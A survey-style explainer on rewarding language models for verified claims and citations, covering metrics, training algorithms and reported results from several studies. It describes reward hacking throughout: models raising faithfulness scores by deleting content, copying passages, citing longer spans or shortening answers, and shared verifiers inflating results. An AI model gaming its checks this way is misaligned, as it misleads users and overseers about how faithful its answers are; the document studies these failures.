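# Does rewarding verified claims make language models more faithful? The reported results

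## What a claim-verification reward is and how its effects are measured

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write statements that no source supports. To reduce this, researchers can train them with a claim-verification reward, which is a score based on how well a text's claims or citations match the evidence. The model writes an answer, an automatic checker scores it against the evidence, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers have worked on such rewards since 2021, first to make models cite passages supplied with the question, and later to train systems that search the web and write long research reports.

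The work has two goals, faithfulness and factuality. Faithfulness is the degree to which a text says only what its sources support, whether or not the sources are right. Factuality is the degree to which its claims are true, which in practice researchers judge by whether retrieved evidence supports them. An answer that accurately repeats a newspaper's mistake is faithful but false. An answer can also be factual but unfaithful, for example if it gives the right date but cites a page with no date on it.

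In mathematics, a training program can compare the model's result with the known one, and in programming it can run the code. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that no program can reliably verify long factual answers, and that human checkers are slow and expensive. The reward therefore comes from an automatic checker that makes mistakes. Training can raise the score without the improvement it should reflect, either by exploiting those mistakes or by changing something the checker never examines. This is usually called reward hacking.

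### The reward loop

The loop begins with a question and the model's answer, which an extraction step splits into sentences or shorter claims. Shorter claims are useful because a sentence often mixes correct and incorrect information. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences combined supported and unsupported information.

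A verifier, usually another language model, then checks each sentence or claim against some evidence and labels it supported or unsupported. A formula turns these labels into a single number, the reward, such as the share of claims that are supported. The training algorithm changes the parameters of the model being trained to raise the reward, and the cycle repeats over thousands of questions. The training verifier is the model or pipeline whose judgments produce the reward.

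In Chen and colleagues' system, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct extracts the claims and judges them against Google search results. The checker they started from took about two minutes per answer. They cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel, which made it practical to score every answer during training.

A verifier that is good enough for a benchmark may still be a poor reward. Min and colleagues compared automatic evaluators with human labels and found that ChatGPT judged individual facts better than a smaller Llama-based evaluator did. But most of ChatGPT's errors came from accepting unsupported facts, so its overall scores were too high. The Llama evaluator's errors were more balanced, and its average scores were closer to the human ones. Balanced errors cancel in a benchmark because it averages over thousands of claims. But a reward is assigned to a single answer,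 and training can amplify the errors that accept unsupported facts.

### What the verifier compares a claim with

In citation training, the verifier checks a sentence against the passages it cites. A positive verdict means that those passages support the sentence. This is the only comparison in use that measures faithfulness to the writer's sources.

Other verifiers search for evidence in Wikipedia or through a search engine and ignore the citations in the text. A claim passes if the verifier finds support for it. The result can differ greatly from what the citations suggest. In biographies by PerplexityAI, a commercial search-based answering system, Min and colleagues found citations on 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones.

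A claim can fail the check without being false. In *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), annotators compared 320 claims with search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted only 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the rest. The automatic version of the check labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported". A reward based on it therefore treats a true but obscure claim the same as an invented one, and favours claims for being well documented as well as for being true.

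The remaining option is to compare the answer with a reference answer that the question's author supplied, such as a name or a year. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called KnowRL that includes this comparison in its reward. A correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1, and declining to answer earns 1. The comparison takes little compute, but it cannot distinguish a model that read the right page from one that guessed, and a correct answer with an irrelevant citation still earns all the points.

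### Citation recall and citation precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, gave exact rules for scoring citations as part of a benchmark called ALCE. Their verifier is a model that decides whether one text entails another. Write φ(P, s) = 1 if the passages P, taken together, entail the sentence s, and 0 otherwise. Let sentence sᵢ cite the set of passages Cᵢ. The sentence scores rᵢ = 1 if it has at least one citation and φ(Cᵢ, sᵢ) = 1, and it scores 0 otherwise. For a text of n sentences,

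$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i .$$

Precision goes citation by citation. A citation c to sentence sᵢ is irrelevant if c alone does not entail the sentence and the sentence's other citations suffice without it:

$$\phi(c, s_i) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(C_i \setminus \{c\},\, s_i) = 1 .$$

A citation scores 1 if its sentence has rᵢ = 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, so every citation in an unsupported sentence scores 0. A second citation that supports the sentence by itself still scores 1, because Gao and colleagues did not want to punish the common habit of citing several sources for an important point. Citation precision is the average of these scores over all citations in the text.

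Suppose an answer has four sentences and five citations. The first two sentences have one supporting citation each. The third has one supporting citation and one that adds no support. The fourth has one citation, which does not support it. Three of the four sentences are supported, so recall is 75%. Three of the five citations support their sentences, so precision is 60%.

Deleting the fourth sentence raises recall to 3/3 (100%) and precision to 3/4 (75%), even though the model has learned nothing about finding or using sources. The shorter answer is more faithful by definition, and deletion is sometimes the right edit. But if the fourth sentence was the one that addressed the question, the reader is worse off despite the higher scores.

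Copying is an even simpler way to score well on citations. Gao and colleagues tested one system that returns the top search passage verbatim and cites it, and another that returns only the passage's first two sentences. Both got almost perfect citation scores. Their flaws show up in ALCE only because it also measures fluency and correctness. The full passage scores badly on fluency, and the two sentences cover too little of the answer to score well on correctness.

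### Claim checkers, factual precision and F1@K

Three tools for checking claims against independently found evidence recur in the literature. FActScore splits a biography into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and checks them against Wikipedia. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, extends this to other subjects. It rewrites vague claims so that they stand alone, drops those it classifies as irrelevant and checks the rest with Google Search. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, meaning those that describe a single event or state, and checks each against up to ten search results.

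The choice of claims affects the score before any are verified. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number" and split one sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims. Trivial and repeated claims can distort a score that counts all claims equally. In their comparison, human raters preferred VeriScore's claim lists 93% of the time.

All three tools yield factual precision. If a response contains T claims and the evidence supports S of them,

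$$P = \frac{S}{T} .$$

S is the level of detail. FActScore averages P over only the prompts that the model answers, so it excludes refusals. Min and colleagues warn that a model can score higher by abstaining or by writing fewer facts, and they recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of facts with the score.

SAFE's authors added a recall term to counter this, and VeriScore adopted it. It credits supported claims up to a fixed number K:

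$$R_K = \min\!\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K},$$

with F1@K = 0 when S = 0. The constant K has a large effect. Take one response with 10 claims, 9 of them supported, and another with 30 claims, 18 of them supported. At K = 20 the short response scores 0.60 and the long one 0.72, even though the long one contains twelve unsupported claims against one. At K = 9 the order reverses, to 0.95 against 0.75. Published scores move just as much. *HalluLens* (2025) lists GPT-4 Turbo at 95.0 for K = 64 and at 66.4 for K = 178.

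F1@K is hard to compare between papers because they set K differently. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that the compared models produce in a domain. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) also uses VeriScore, but sets K to the median number of supported claims and uses GPT-5 as the judge. Chen and colleagues reject K as a "semi-arbitrary constant" and report precision and detail level separately, which lets readers see which of the two changed.

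### How training raises the number

The algorithms differ mainly in what they do with the verifier's scores.

Rejection sampling is the simplest way to train a model with a claim-verification reward. The model writes several answers to each question, the verifier scores them, and ordinary fine-tuning then teaches the model to imitate the best ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives 10 to 30 or more answers per question as typical. Best-of-N sampling also picks the best answer but skips the fine-tuning, so it leaves the model unchanged.

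Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same question, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one without a separate reward model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) in *KTO*. It needs no pairs, only a label of desirable or undesirable for each answer.

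Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes new answers throughout training and learns from their scores. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a clipped objective that removes the incentive for very large updates. PPO also trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, and an answer gets credit only if its reward exceeds that estimate.

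Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), replaces that second network with a comparison inside a group of answers to the same question. The i-th answer, with reward rᵢ, gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)} .$$

If four answers have factual precision of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, the mean is 0.7. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last two less likely. The second has no effect because its precision equals the mean.

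DPO and KTO usually train on a fixed collection of answers, whereas PPO and GRPO keep sampling new ones from the model as it changes. Lambert puts DPO slightly behind reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, but considers the data and the starting model far more important than the algorithm. Fresh sampling also has a drawback when the verifier is fallible, because the model keeps producing new kinds of answer and training reinforces any kind that the verifier wrongly accepts.

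### Four questions for a reported gain

The size of a reported gain depends on the baseline, because most methods start with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, which can raise scores by itself. Chen and colleagues report average factual precision of 45.0% for the Llama chat model they started from, 55.9% after supervised fine-tuning and 68.1% after reinforcement learning with GRPO. Reinforcement learning therefore added 12.2 of the 23.1 points gained. This split doesn't fully separate the verifier's effect from that of supervised training, because the verifier also helped select the supervised examples. Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and kept the one with the best VeriScore precision.

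A gain can be reported in percentage points or as a relative change. A rise in the share of supported claims from 45.0% to 68.1% is 23.1 percentage points, or 51% in relative terms. It is also a 42% relative cut in the share of unsupported claims, from 55.0% to 31.9%. Chen and colleagues report a fall of 23.1 percentage points in the hallucination rate and a 23% increase in detail level. Although the two figures look alike, the second is a relative change in a different measure, the number of supported claims per answer, which rose from 23.5 to 29.0.

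Precision can rise because an answer got shorter, as the deletion example showed, so detail has to be measured too. The number of supported claims is a better measure of detail than length, since invented claims also take up space. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that recites the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question, which would score very well on both precision and detail but be useless. They therefore also report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge model prefers the trained model's answer to the original model's. Their DPO variant reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as GRPO, and gave slightly more detail than the untrained model, but its win rate was 37.8%, compared with 54.4% for GRPO.

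Scoring a trained model with the verifier used to train it is the least informative test, because a real improvement and a successful exploit both raise the score. ALCE shows how selecting answers by an automatic metric can inflate that metric. Gao and colleagues sampled four answers per question and kept the one with the best automatic citation recall. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the automatic score rose by 8.6 points, from 75.3 to 83.9, while the score from human annotators rose by 4.6, from 74.7 to 79.3. The two scores had been almost equal before selection, as they generally are on ordinary output. The gap was smaller on ELI5, a set of explanatory questions from Reddit, where the automatic score rose by 10.2 points and the human score by 8.9. Training optimizes the same metric much more strongly than choosing among four answers does.

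Keeping the pipeline and changing the models inside it is somewhat better. Chen and colleagues trained against a version of VeriScore that used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and evaluated with VeriScore's original extractor and verifier, which they call "partial evidence" against overfitting to one judge. The evidence is partial because both versions extract claims by the same method and consult the same search engine. Changing only the evidence source may not add much independence either. *FactAlign* (2024) follows SAFE's procedure with a Wikipedia retriever in place of Google, and its counts of supported claims still correlate at 0.93 with SAFE's.

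A stronger test is to use a held-out verifier, a checker that was never used in training and has its own way of splitting text, its own evidence and its own judge model. It can still miss the same problems as the training verifier, for example if both ignore relevance.

Human annotators come last in this ranking and are the most independent, but they are also the least used. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to check a single biography, and Chen and colleagues cite that cost as their reason for not using human evaluation. Annotators also disagree with each other. When three of them judged the same 50 claims against search results for Song and colleagues, all three agreed on 82% of the claims. Automatic checkers can come close to that level of agreement on ordinary text. In a later audit by Amatya and colleagues, VeriScore matched the human consensus on 84% of claims.

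## Rewarding citations to supplied passages, 2021–2025

Early work on citation training based the reward on human preferences. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model searched the web, saved quotations and then wrote an answer that cited them. Raters compared about 21,500 pairs of answers for accuracy, coherence and usefulness, using the quotations to judge accuracy. The researchers trained a reward model on most of these comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer. The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one that the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred these answers 68% of the time to those of the same model without the selection step, and 56% of the time to answers that people had written with the same browser. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model helped less,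 and raters preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 58% of the time.

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) asked raters whether each answer from DeepMind's GopherCite was plausible and whether its quotation supported it. They trained a reward model to predict these judgments along with the raters' overall preferences. Raters judged 80% of the answers to short factual questions both plausible and supported, and 67% of the answers to ELI5's explanatory questions. When the system declined to answer the one-third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, the rates for the rest rose to 90% and 80%.

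Menick and colleagues did not think this solved the problem of false answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, the model could find quotations that supported false claims. The training also does not check whether the model made a claim because of the supporting quotation, so the quotation may not be the reason for the claim.

### An automatic verifier for citations

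The ALCE benchmark let a program replace the raters. Gao and colleagues took 1,000 questions each from ASQA, ELI5 and QAMPARI. QAMPARI's answers are lists, such as the films in which an actress appeared. The evidence comes from passages of about 100 words, with 21 million from Wikipedia for ASQA and QAMPARI, and 899 million from the web for ELI5. A search step supplies a few passages with each question, and the model cites them by number.

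Correctness is scored separately. For ASQA, the score is the share of reference answers that appear word for word in the text. QAMPARI is scored the same way, except that five correct entries earn full marks. For ELI5, a language model draws three claims from the reference answer, and the score is the share of those claims that the text entails.

The verdicts on citations come from TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters. They matched those of human annotators 85.1% of the time for citation recall and 77.6% for citation precision. TRUE was weakest at detecting irrelevant citations, and annotators agreed with only 66.1% of the ones it marked. Its verdicts are only yes or no, so it cannot recognize a citation that supports part of a sentence, and a reward based on it will penalize some useful citations.

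### Three rewards at three places in the answer

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, turned ALCE's scores into training rewards. They used LLaMA-2-7B, Meta's open 7-billion-parameter model, and about 3,000 questions split evenly among the three datasets, with five passages per question. With prompting alone, the model cited sources for very few of its sentences, so they first used supervised training to teach it to imitate cited answers written by ChatGPT, and then applied the rewards.

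At the end of the answer, the model gains 0.2 for each reference fact it included and loses 0.2 for each one it missed. At the end of each sentence, it gains 0.2 if the cited passages entail the sentence and loses 0.2 if they do not. At the closing bracket of each citation, it gains or loses 0.2 depending on whether the citation is relevant under ALCE's rule. The total is

$$R = 0.2\,\bigl[(f^{+}-f^{-}) + (s^{+}-s^{-}) + (c^{+}-c^{-})\bigr],$$

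where f, s and c count reference facts, sentences and citations, and the signs separate those that pass from those that fail. QAMPARI has one exception: missing facts cost nothing once the answer contains five correct ones.

In the earlier deletion example, three of the answer's four sentences are supported and three of its five citations are relevant. If the answer includes two of three reference facts, R is 0.8. Deleting the unsupported sentence and its one bad citation raises R to 1.2. But if that sentence contained one of the reference facts, R stays at 0.8, because losing the fact lowers R by as much as the deletion otherwise raises it. The correctness reward therefore offsets the incentive to delete, but only for facts on the reference list. Because R is a sum rather than a share, a model can also raise it by adding supported sentences.

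Huang and colleagues tried rejection sampling, PPO, and PPO after rejection sampling. Their rejection sampling builds answers sentence by sentence. At each step, the model generates two continuations for each of eight partial answers and keeps the eight with the highest reward. PPO applies each reward at the part of the text it scores and adds a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

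The combination gave the best citation scores overall. The table shows how LLaMA-2-7B scored at each stage, with ChatGPT for comparison.

| Measure | Prompted only | After imitating ChatGPT | After reward training | ChatGPT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ASQA, citation recall | 14.1 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 74.7 |
| ASQA, citation precision | 15.3 | 68.0 | 76.3 | 71.0 |
| ASQA, correctness | 34.2 | 35.6 | 40.1 | 40.0 |
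| QAMPARI, citation recall | 7.5 | 18.7 | 19.5 | 17.7 |
| QAMPARI, citation precision | 7.7 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| QAMPARI, correctness (recall) | 8.2 | 17.3 | 16.7 | 18.3 |
| ELI5, citation recall | 14.4 | 49.7 | 60.9 | 50.9 |
| ELI5, citation precision | 8.9 | 45.7 | 60.2 | 47.6 |
| ELI5, correctness | 7.8 | 12.0 | 11.5 | 13.5 |

On ASQA, imitation raised citation recall by 60.7 points and reward training raised it by only 3.0. Reward training improved precision more, by 8.3 points. On ELI5 it added 11.2 points to recall and 14.5 to precision, and on QAMPARI it added about one point to each. Huang and colleagues suspect that QAMPARI gained least because its answers are lists, while the other two datasets train the model on ordinary prose.

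Imitation training brought the small model roughly level with ChatGPT, and reward training then took it well past ChatGPT on ELI5. Correctness on ELI5 fell slightly, but a model that keeps to the five supplied passages cannot score well on that measure, because the passages covered only 9.1% of the reference claims.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the placement of the rewards matters by training models that received the same total in one sum at the end of the answer. With rejection sampling and PPO combined, these models reached a citation recall of 74.9 on ASQA, no better than imitation alone. On ELI5, recall rose by 5.9 points, about half the gain from the fine-grained version. Most of the difference seems to come from rejection sampling, though. The whole-answer version chooses among 16 finished answers, whereas the fine-grained version can discard a bad sentence as soon as it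 appears. With PPO alone, where only the placement differs, the fine-grained version was 2.3 points better in precision on ASQA and 0.5 points worse in recall on ELI5.

Huang and colleagues then removed parts of the reward, using rejection sampling on one dataset at a time. When they rewarded only correctness, citation recall on ASQA fell from 69.3 before reward training to 49.5, compared with 77.7 under all three rewards. The answers became longer and included more reference facts. Citation precision held up better, at 67.5, probably because the model left many sentences without a citation, which lowers recall but not precision. When they rewarded only citations, recall on ASQA rose to 79.4, but the correctness score on QAMPARI fell from 17.5 to 12.6.

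### New questions and missing sentences

Some of these gains may come from the choice of verifier, because TRUE both supplied the rewards for rejection sampling and scored the finished models. For PPO, Huang and colleagues switched to a smaller entailment model to save computing time, which made the test of that stage somewhat more independent. Rejection sampling alone, which shared its verifier with the test, raised citation recall on ELI5 by 9.1 points and precision by 9.3, while PPO alone raised them by 1.6 and 5.4. The two methods also differ in other ways, so this gap does not measure how much the shared verifier inflated the scores.

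ExpertQA, a set of 2,169 questions that require specialist knowledge, was used to test whether the gains carry over to unfamiliar questions. The share of sentences supported by their citations rose from 51.3% after imitation to 66.1% after reward training. FActScore, which measures factual accuracy without using the citations, rose only from 83.5 to 83.8. Reward training therefore made the answers more faithful to the passages but not noticeably more accurate. The prompted model had already scored 82.8 on FActScore, though only 19.6% of its sentences were supported.

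Over the same two stages, the total number of sentences on ExpertQA fell from 7,293 to 6,256. Multiplying these totals by the support rates gives about 3,740 supported sentences before reward training and 4,140 after it. If the model had only dropped 1,037 unsupported sentences, the support rate would have reached 59.8%, so deletion can explain at most 8.5 points of the 14.8-point increase.

Judging by sentence counts, which are a crude measure of detail, rejection sampling added supported statements and PPO then removed some of them. After rejection sampling alone, the model wrote 7,450 sentences, of which 63.5%, or about 4,730, were supported. Adding PPO raised the support rate by another 2.6 points but reduced the number of supported sentences by almost 600.

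Huang and colleagues read 30 answers from the final model, ten from each ALCE dataset, and classified the citation errors. Their percentages correspond to 19 errors. In twelve, the model had misread its sources, ten times by distorting a single passage and twice by combining passages wrongly. For example, one passage mentioned an album that the singer Michael Kiske had released under the name "Kiske", and the model listed Kiske as a band. Another six errors were redundant citations. In one of these, the model answered a question about spin in quantum mechanics from memory and cited passages that did not contain the answer. In the remaining error, the model mixed up the passage numbers. Huang and colleagues did not ask human raters to compare the model before and after reward training.

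They also noticed that the answers had become more extractive (closer to the wording of the passages). Copied wording easily passes an entailment check.

### Training on one checker and scoring with another

Aly, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models*, used one model to check citations during training and another to score the results. Their method, CaLF, is a kind of rejection sampling that starts from four example answers with citations. The language model writes varied answers to new questions, and a small checker called AlignScore filters out those with weak citations or too few of the expected facts. The language model trains on the rest, and the cycle repeats. Training gives more weight to words that strongly affect AlignScore's output, such as names. TRUE, which has a different architecture and different training data,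 scores the trained model's answers.

The main measure is citation F1, the harmonic mean of citation recall and precision. With MistralOrca, an open 7-billion-parameter model, CaLF reached 81.5 on ASQA, compared with 62.6 for ordinary fine-tuning on the four examples. On ELI5 the scores were 73.1 and 57.7.

Aly and colleagues also tested the effect of using the same checker for training and scoring. They ran a reduced version of CaLF on ASQA, with 32 training answers and no extra weight on important words, and changed only the checker that selected the answers. They rated each checker by AUC, which measures how well it separates supported from unsupported text.

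| Checker used in training | Quality of the checker (AUC) | Citation F1 of the trained model, scored by TRUE |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeBERTa-based checker | 79.5 | 72.5 |
| TRUE | 82.7 | 81.9 |
| AlignScore | 84.8 | 74.0 |
| Newer T5-based checker | 87.8 | 77.7 |

Leaving TRUE aside, better checkers produced better models. TRUE's quality is between that of the DeBERTa checker and AlignScore, so a model trained with it should score around 73, but it scored 81.9, an excess of about 8 points. Aly and colleagues think that the biases of the model shared by training and evaluation most likely leaked into the evaluation. The excess is roughly as much as reward training added to citation precision in Huang and colleagues' ASQA experiment, and more than it added to recall. The experiments differ too much to subtract one figure from the other, but a shared verifier can clearly produce a gain of that size.

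Human raters confirmed that the full version of CaLF improves citations. They judged 90 of its answers and 90 from a baseline, the model fine-tuned on four examples. Citation F1 was 91.5 for CaLF and 72.7 for the baseline. The baseline is weak, but this is still much better evidence than another automatic score. On ELI5, however, the raters found CaLF's answers less informative, giving them 3.3 out of 5, compared with 4.13 for the baseline. Search results for ELI5 are often poor, and CaLF kept to them, while the baseline could draw on its memory.

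CaLF also improved factuality less than it improved citations. On biographies, it raised citation recall from 69.3 to 92.7, but FActScore only from 78.7 to 83.4. This was partly because the search often returned pages about someone else. When the models declined to answer unless a page title matched the person's name, FActScore rose to 88.9 for CaLF and 86.1 for the baseline. This filter raised the baseline's FActScore more than citation training did.

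In *FineRef*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also trained with AlignScore and scored with TRUE, but they had the model revise its work. The model writes a first draft, labels each citation as correct, mismatched (the passage does not support the sentence) or irrelevant (the passage does not bear on the question), and then writes a corrected answer. A supervised stage teaches this routine. Reinforcement learning then rewards accurate labels, drafts that reach set thresholds for both citations and correctness, and corrections at least as good as the first draft on both.

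In their ablation on ASQA, reinforcement learning raised citation F1 from 80.6 after the supervised stage to 85.2, and correctness from 40.8 to 43.4. The citation gain was measured with a scorer that had no part in training. Much of the final score depends on revision, since the trained model's first drafts reached only 77.4. Two people checked the automatic citation labels on 400 test samples and found over 90% of them accurate, but they did not rate the finished answers.

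Without the label for irrelevant passages, correctness on ASQA fell from 43.4 to 39.9, because a model that looks only for support can cite a passage accurately and still fail to answer the question. When Peng and colleagues also replaced one supplied passage with a fluent but irrelevant one, CaLF's correctness dropped sharply and FineRef kept a clear lead.

Citation training transferred better from ELI5 to ASQA than from ASQA to ELI5. After training on ELI5, CaLF scored 79.5 on ASQA and FineRef 81.3, both within four points of the versions trained on ASQA. After training on ASQA, CaLF scored 57.3 on ELI5, compared with 73.1 when trained on ELI5, and FineRef scored 59.1, compared with 76.3. Aly and colleagues attribute the drop to ELI5's broader questions and its web sources, which differ greatly from Wikipedia. CaLF still beat ordinary fine-tuning, which scored 40.4 in the same test.

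### Rewards without an entailment model

If a dataset lists the passages that each question requires, training can compare citations with that list. *RAG-RL* (2025) describes such a reward:

$$R_{\text{citations}} = \gamma_{\text{correct}} \cdot \text{Recall} - \gamma_{\text{incorrect}} \cdot n_{\text{incorrect}}.$$

Recall is the share of required passages that the model cites, n is the number of wrong citations, and the two constants set how much each matters. A separate reward covers the final answer. This method takes little compute and has no verifier for the model to fool, but the citation reward doesn't depend on what the model wrote about the passage. It would therefore miss the most common error in Huang and colleagues' sample, a distorted reading of a passage. *DR Tulu* (2025) instead uses a judge model to check each claim in a long report against its citations.

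Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, took the reward from the language model's own probabilities. Their method comes closer to the question that GopherCite left open, whether the cited text is the reason for the claim. If a statement r cites the sentences E in a document C, the reward is

$$\text{Reward} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E).$$

The reward is high when the cited sentences alone make the statement likely and the rest of the document does not. For example, if the log-probability of a statement is −12 given only the cited sentences and −25 given everything else, the reward is 13. A citation to unrelated text would score near zero or below, because the model could produce the statement just as easily without it. The reward measures which text the model relied on, not whether that text supports the statement. A model that misreads a sentence may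 assign a high probability to its misreading given that sentence alone.

Chuang and colleagues started from LongCite-8B, a model already trained to cite on 45,000 examples. For each statement, they sampled ten citations and kept the one with the highest reward, leaving the statement unchanged. They built pairs of original and improved answers from 2,000 documents with questions, then trained the model on these pairs with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs less memory. GPT-4o, which was not used to compute the reward, scored the results on five long-document tasks, and no human raters took part.

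Average citation F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.9, and to 79.1 when the trained model also selected the best of ten citations for each statement. Correctness barely changed, from 69.6 to 69.8. As in Huang and colleagues' experiment, the supervised stage accounted for most of the improvement. The closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 19.7 with prompting, 54 points below LongCite-8B.

The two answers in each training pair make the same statements and differ only in their citations. The reward therefore improves citation scores by teaching the model to cite better evidence. It does not directly make the text more faithful, because it does not train the model to drop statements that the document does not support.

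Even with this reward, the selected citations were slightly longer than the originals, and a model trained directly on them learned to cite more text. On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several documents, citation precision fell from 77.9 to 62.9, while the average citation grew from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens (words or parts of words). Chuang and colleagues then added random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the rejected answers, so that length no longer distinguished selected answers from rejected ones. With this change, precision rose to 82.3, although citations still grew to 105.7 tokens. When they trained on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000, citations averaged 195.2 tokens, and citation F1 on HotpotQA fell from 71.5 to 64.4, almost exactly where it had been before training.

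## Training on preferences for factually precise answers, 2023–2024

A reward for citations only works when the model has passages to cite, but chatbots often answer from memory. From 2023, researchers trained such models with claim checkers like FActScore, which retrieve their own evidence. The checker, which is needed only during training, scores several answers to each question, usually by factual precision. Researchers then use DPO or KTO to train the model to favour the higher-scoring answers.

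These experiments measure factuality, not faithfulness, because an answer written from memory has no sources to be faithful to. They also don't test how the trained model would treat a user's document, which it might rely on less after training. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?*, tested four techniques meant to make Llama-2-7B-Chat more factual. Their prompts supplied invented facts, for example that Stan Lee created the television show WWE Velocity, and asked questions whose answers depended on them. With ten worked examples in the prompt, the unmodified model gave the answer that followed from the supplied facts 81.3% of the time, and the modified versions did so between 32.7% and 67.5% of the time. The techniques alter the model's internal activations or its choice of words, and none uses preference training, so these results only suggest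 a possible risk for the methods below.

### Ranking answers by factual precision

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) introduced a method now known as FactTune in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They used Llama models with 7 billion parameters to write short biographies and answer questions about medical conditions. For each of 296 people in the training set, the model wrote ten biographies, which the researchers scored with FActScore. Any two biographies of the same person with different scores formed a training pair, giving up to 45 pairs per person and 13,320 in total.

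DPO started from a model that had already had supervised training on all the sampled answers, good and bad. That model is a useful baseline because it had seen the same answers without any signal about which were more accurate.

Tian and colleagues also tried a score that uses no evidence. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, Llama-1-7B answered it 20 times, and the score was the share of answers that matched the most common one. The table shows facts per answer for Llama-2-7B on people and conditions outside the training set.

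| Version of Llama-2-7B | Biographies, correct / incorrect | Biographies, share correct | Medical, correct / incorrect | Medical, share correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervised stage only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| DPO on FActScore pairs | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
| DPO on confidence pairs | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |
| Meta's chat version | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |

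Training on FActScore pairs raised the share of correct facts by 19.4 points on biographies and 14.8 on medical questions. The number of correct facts rose too, so the model did more than delete errors. On biographies, training with the confidence score instead raised the share about three-quarters as much without using Wikipedia, although the number of correct facts fell slightly. Much of the improvement may therefore come from teaching the model to avoid claims it is unsure of.

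Because FActScore supplied both the reward and these results, Tian and colleagues had people check answers from the Llama-1 version against Wikipedia. On biographies, the share of facts that raters judged correct rose from 58.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 26.4 points, compared with 25.2 by FActScore. On medical questions, FActScore overstated the improvement, with a gain of 27.2 points compared with the raters' 17.6. The answers also became less natural. GPT-4 rated the trained model's tone as less conversational than the baseline's for 77.5% of 40 Llama-1 samples, and some biographies no longer followed chronological order.

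### A pair in which the shorter answer wins

Ranking by factual precision can teach a model to write less. Suppose a user asks for a detailed account of a famous bridge, and the model writes two answers:

- Answer A has 150 words and 20 claims, of which 19 are supported. Its precision is 0.95.
- Answer B has 900 words and 120 claims, of which 96 are supported. Its precision is 0.80.

A is the preferred answer, although B contains five times as many supported claims. DPO then raises the probability of everything in A, including its one unsupported claim, and lowers the probability of everything in B, including its 96 supported claims. If most pairs look like this, the model can learn to write short answers.

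F1@K reverses the ranking because it also measures recall. With K = 100, A has a recall of 0.19 and an F1 of 0.32, while B has a recall of 0.96 and an F1 of 0.87.

Length matching keeps precision as the score but discards pairs whose lengths differ too much. In the DPO experiment by Chen and colleagues, the preferred answer had to be within 10% of the rejected answer's length and have a precision more than 0.1 higher. A and B fail this test. If the model had also written an answer C with 140 words and 20 claims, 14 of them supported, A and C would qualify, because A is 7% longer than C and its precision is 0.25 higher.

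Length matching removes the incentive to write shorter answers but adds no incentive to include more facts. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, supported claims per answer still rose from 17.5 before DPO to 25.7 after it, though a judge model usually preferred the original model's answers.

### Factuality alongside helpfulness

FactTune covered two narrow tasks, whereas *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) aimed to improve a general assistant. It first tested which answers a model should learn from. Llama-2-7B scored 55.4 on FActScore for biographies when it could consult retrieved passages, compared with 39.1 from memory. But training the model to prefer the retrieval-based answers to those from memory lowered its score without retrieval from 35.7 after the supervised stage to 23.5. Training on pairs made only from the model's own answers and ranked by FActScore raised the score from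 37.9 to 41.6. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to training on facts from the retrieved passages that the model did not know, which taught it to state things it could not recall.

The main experiment used the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. Standard training made the model less factual. The pretrained model scored 53.1 on biographies when the prompt included five examples. The score was 44.7 after supervised training on human-written answers, and 42.3 after DPO on pairs of answers ranked by how well they followed instructions.

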